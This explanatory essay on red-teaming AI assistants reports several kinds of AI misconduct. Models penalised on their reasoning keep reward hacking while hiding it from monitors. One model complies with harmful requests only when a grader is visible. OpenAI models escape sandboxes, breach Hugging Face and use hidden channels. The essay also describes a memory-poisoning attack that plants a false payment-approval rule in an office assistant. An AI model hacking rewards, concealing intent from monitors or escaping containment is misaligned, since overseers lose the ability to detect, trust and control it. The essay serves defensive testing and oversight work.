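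Google observed something close to this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning by the end of the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

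If the signs of hacking reliably indicate the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone searching the model's reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the omissions.

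OpenAI had reported the same effect the year before. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second model to read a reasoning model's thoughts and look for cheating. When they penalised thoughts that revealed the cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention. Landymore describes this result in *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired*.

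Penalising the bad action itself can work better. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about reward hacking, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. Once the model began to hack, its misalignment scores rose on all six evaluations, which included tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. When they penalised the hacks in a comparison run on the same tasks, the scores did not rise.

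MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to repair the misaligned model with ordinary safety training on chat-style requests. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned when working as an agent. For the office assistant, the equivalent mistake would be to train and test it only on conversations about false approval rules, without checking what it does when it prepares a payment. Three remedies worked in their experiments: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, so that it didn't learn to associate hacking with bad behaviour in general.

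Later experiments suggest that misalignment spreads to other behaviour less regularly than this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to repeat the work with open models. The models hacked consistently but became broadly misaligned only in some evaluations. With a KL penalty, which limits how far training can move a model from its starting point, they learned to hack while their written reasoning described honest attempts at the task. Nobody had penalised the reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of honest behaviour even when training never scored it.

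Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained in August 2026 on the worst environments it could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but refused harmful requests from ordinary users, unless the prompt said that the request would be graded and a grader was visible. Because its compliance with harmful requests depended on a visible grader, the office team should rerun its attacks both with and without signs of a test. Either version alone could miss a failure.

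### Keeping some tests out of training

The main remedy is to divide each class of attack before work on the fix begins. The team might write ten kinds of false rule, give six to the people building the fix, and withhold the other four. It should divide them by kind, not wording, because a paraphrase of a training example is hardly a new test. If the assistant resists the six kinds but still accepts the other four, it has learned the examples without learning the principle behind them.

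Each time the team changes the fix in response to a hidden test's result, some information about the test leaks into the fix, so the team should replace tests it has used. It must also keep the logs of hidden tests out of the monthly training data, and written instructions may not be enough. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for repeated accidents of this kind with its models' written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT).

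The team should also score the assistant's actions. Records show whether a payment had a second approval, so the assistant can't improve its score by describing the payment differently.

Developers can still use findings to guide repairs without building them into the model's reward. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Google says it uses signals from its monitors to harden its systems but avoids using the monitors' outputs as a training signal. Anthropic took a similar approach in February 2026, when it noticed that Mythos Preview was exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. As in OpenAI's sycophancy case, the model had learned to satisfy the measure, here by adding excessive caveats. Xataka reports that Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

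### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose the team reruns the attack after the fix and finds nothing. How much this should reassure it depends on the test's *power*, the chance that the test would detect the threat if it existed. Let *b* be the team's belief, before the test, that a delayed threat exists, and *w* the power. Bayes' rule gives the belief after a clean result:

P(threat | clean) = P(clean | threat) × P(threat) / P(clean)

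If the threat exists, the test misses it with probability 1 − *w*. If it doesn't exist, the result is always clean, assuming no false alarms. The total chance of a clean result is therefore *b*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *b*), which simplifies to 1 − *bw*, and the new belief is

*b*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *bw*)

If the prior probability that a system contains a delayed threat is 30%, we would expect 300 of 1,000 such systems to contain one. A test with 5% power finds 15 of the 300 and leaves 985 clean results, 285 of them from systems with the threat, so a clean result lowers the probability only to 29%. A test with 60% power finds 180 and leaves 820 clean results, 120 of them from systems with the threat, so a clean result lowers the probability to 15%. To lower it to 5%, a test would need about 88% power.

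A one-week test could easily have a power of 5% or less against a threat that appears only after the monthly merging of notes. The team can estimate the power by asking someone else to plant known delayed threats in 20 copies. If the test finds 12, the estimated power is 60%, but with so few copies the true power could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. After a clean result, the team's belief that the threat is present would be 22% if the power is 36%, and 8% if it is 81%. The real power may be lower still, because planted threats tend to resemble those the team already knows.

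A second clean result from an independent test with 60% power would lower the belief from 15% to 6%. Running the same test again might not lower it at all, because if the first run missed the threat by ending too early, every rerun will miss it too.

An update should raise the belief again, because it may introduce a threat that was not there before. If *u* is the chance that one update does so, the belief after the update is

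*b* + (1 − *b*)*u*

With *u* at 5%, a belief of 15% rises to 19% after one monthly update and is back to about 30% after four. By then, the fairly good test no longer provides any reassurance, even though nobody has found anything wrong.

Monthly testing keeps the belief low if the test is powerful enough. After a long run of clean results, each test lowers the belief by as much as each update raises it, and the belief just before each test settles at *u*/*w*. For a test with 60% power, that is 5%/60%, or about 8%, and the belief falls to about 4% just after the test. With 5% power, the belief keeps rising towards certainty even if every result is clean. These figures are rough because they assume that updates never remove a threat and that each test's misses are independent. The value of *u* is also a guess, though a team can improve it by counting how many past updates opened a new route.

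### Adding the finding to shared lists

Other organisations use similar assistants and may face the same attack. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In autumn 2025, MITRE added "AI Agent Context Poisoning" to the catalogue, with memory as one of its sub-techniques. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025, and the sixth is "Memory & Context Poisoning".

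The false approval rule fits both entries, so it doesn't need a new one. The company could still offer it to ATLAS as a case study that describes the route, the delay and the fix but omits the text of the email. A finding that fits no entry is more valuable to others, and the team should describe it as a class of threat so that others can recognise it in their own systems.

When either list gains an entry, the team can also check whether its own threat model has a matching row. But an entry doesn't show how common an attack is or whether a particular assistant is vulnerable, so copying the lists would not replace the table of channels.

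### An incident that changed OpenAI's assumptions

OpenAI had to revise a threat model twice in 2026. In July, some of its models broke out of a sandbox during internal testing and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the sandbox to contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the incident showed that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

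The first revision was incomplete. OpenAI isolated its research systems more strongly, extended its monitoring and reduced the connections through which models might reach the internet, but kept some for uses such as logging and authentication. On 20 September, a model in training got out of its isolated environment through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

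OpenAI then assigned teams of agents, built on its models with the strongest hacking skills, to attack the research environment, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one of the remaining services. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said that the agents also found hidden channels through which agents could communicate and ways to escape from virtual machines. The July incident was one example of a larger class, and OpenAI learned how large that class was only by searching for other examples.

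OpenAI changed its tests along with its assumptions. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models attack the containment continually. This red-teaming is now part of its *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI also prepared for the containment to fail, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

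This is OpenAI's own account, and its main reassurance is that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. That reassurance is limited because OpenAI doesn't say how likely the search was to find such a route if one existed. Still, the case is a good model for smaller teams in one respect, since OpenAI fixed the fault and also changed the assumption behind its defences that the fault had exposed.

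### Testing without follow-through

Many red-team findings never lead to a revised threat model. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" when an organisation has no process for turning findings into improvements. They recommend that organisations track each issue, prioritise it by risk, mitigate it and verify that the fix causes no new problems.

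They also object to the narrow focus on models. Red-teaming began in the military as a way to challenge assumptions, and they want AI teams to do this throughout a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. They recommend bringing together people from different fields, imagining failures before development begins, and having a dedicated defensive team work alongside the attackers. In the invented case, a test of the model alone would have shown that it treats false minutes as true. Someone who understood the accounts department would also have asked why the assistant could waive an approval, and that question led to the strongest fix.

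The usual objection is that all this takes too much computing power and time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covered, and that the security work delayed research. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and found problems in more than 10% of them. The office team needed 40 copies and 120 simulated weeks to reproduce a single finding.

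Under Majumdar and colleagues' approach, a company can leave a minor finding unfixed if a named person accepts the risk in writing and reviews it after the next major update. This takes little effort, and it prevents a decision made about the assistant in January from automatically applying to the updated version in June.

A better reason for caution is that publishing an attack makes it easier to use. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. The team can usually share the attack's class, preconditions and fix while withholding its text. It should also keep that text away from the assistant, because a report saved in a shared folder could plant the false approval rule again when somebody asks the assistant for a summary.

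Companies may also have worse reasons to keep quiet, since a list of failures is embarrassing and may end up in court. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outside assessors can reduce the temptation to hide bad news if their contracts protect them. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal models, data and monitoring systems. Its terms with one of them, Apollo Research, allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential material from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the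 employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The office company can tell the people affected by its finding without a contract like this. If the fault is in the provider's memory system, the company should tell the provider first, with enough detail to reproduce the fault and a date after which it will warn others. Employees need to know before that date. Until the payment system is repaired, they should check the second approval themselves on every invoice the assistant prepares.
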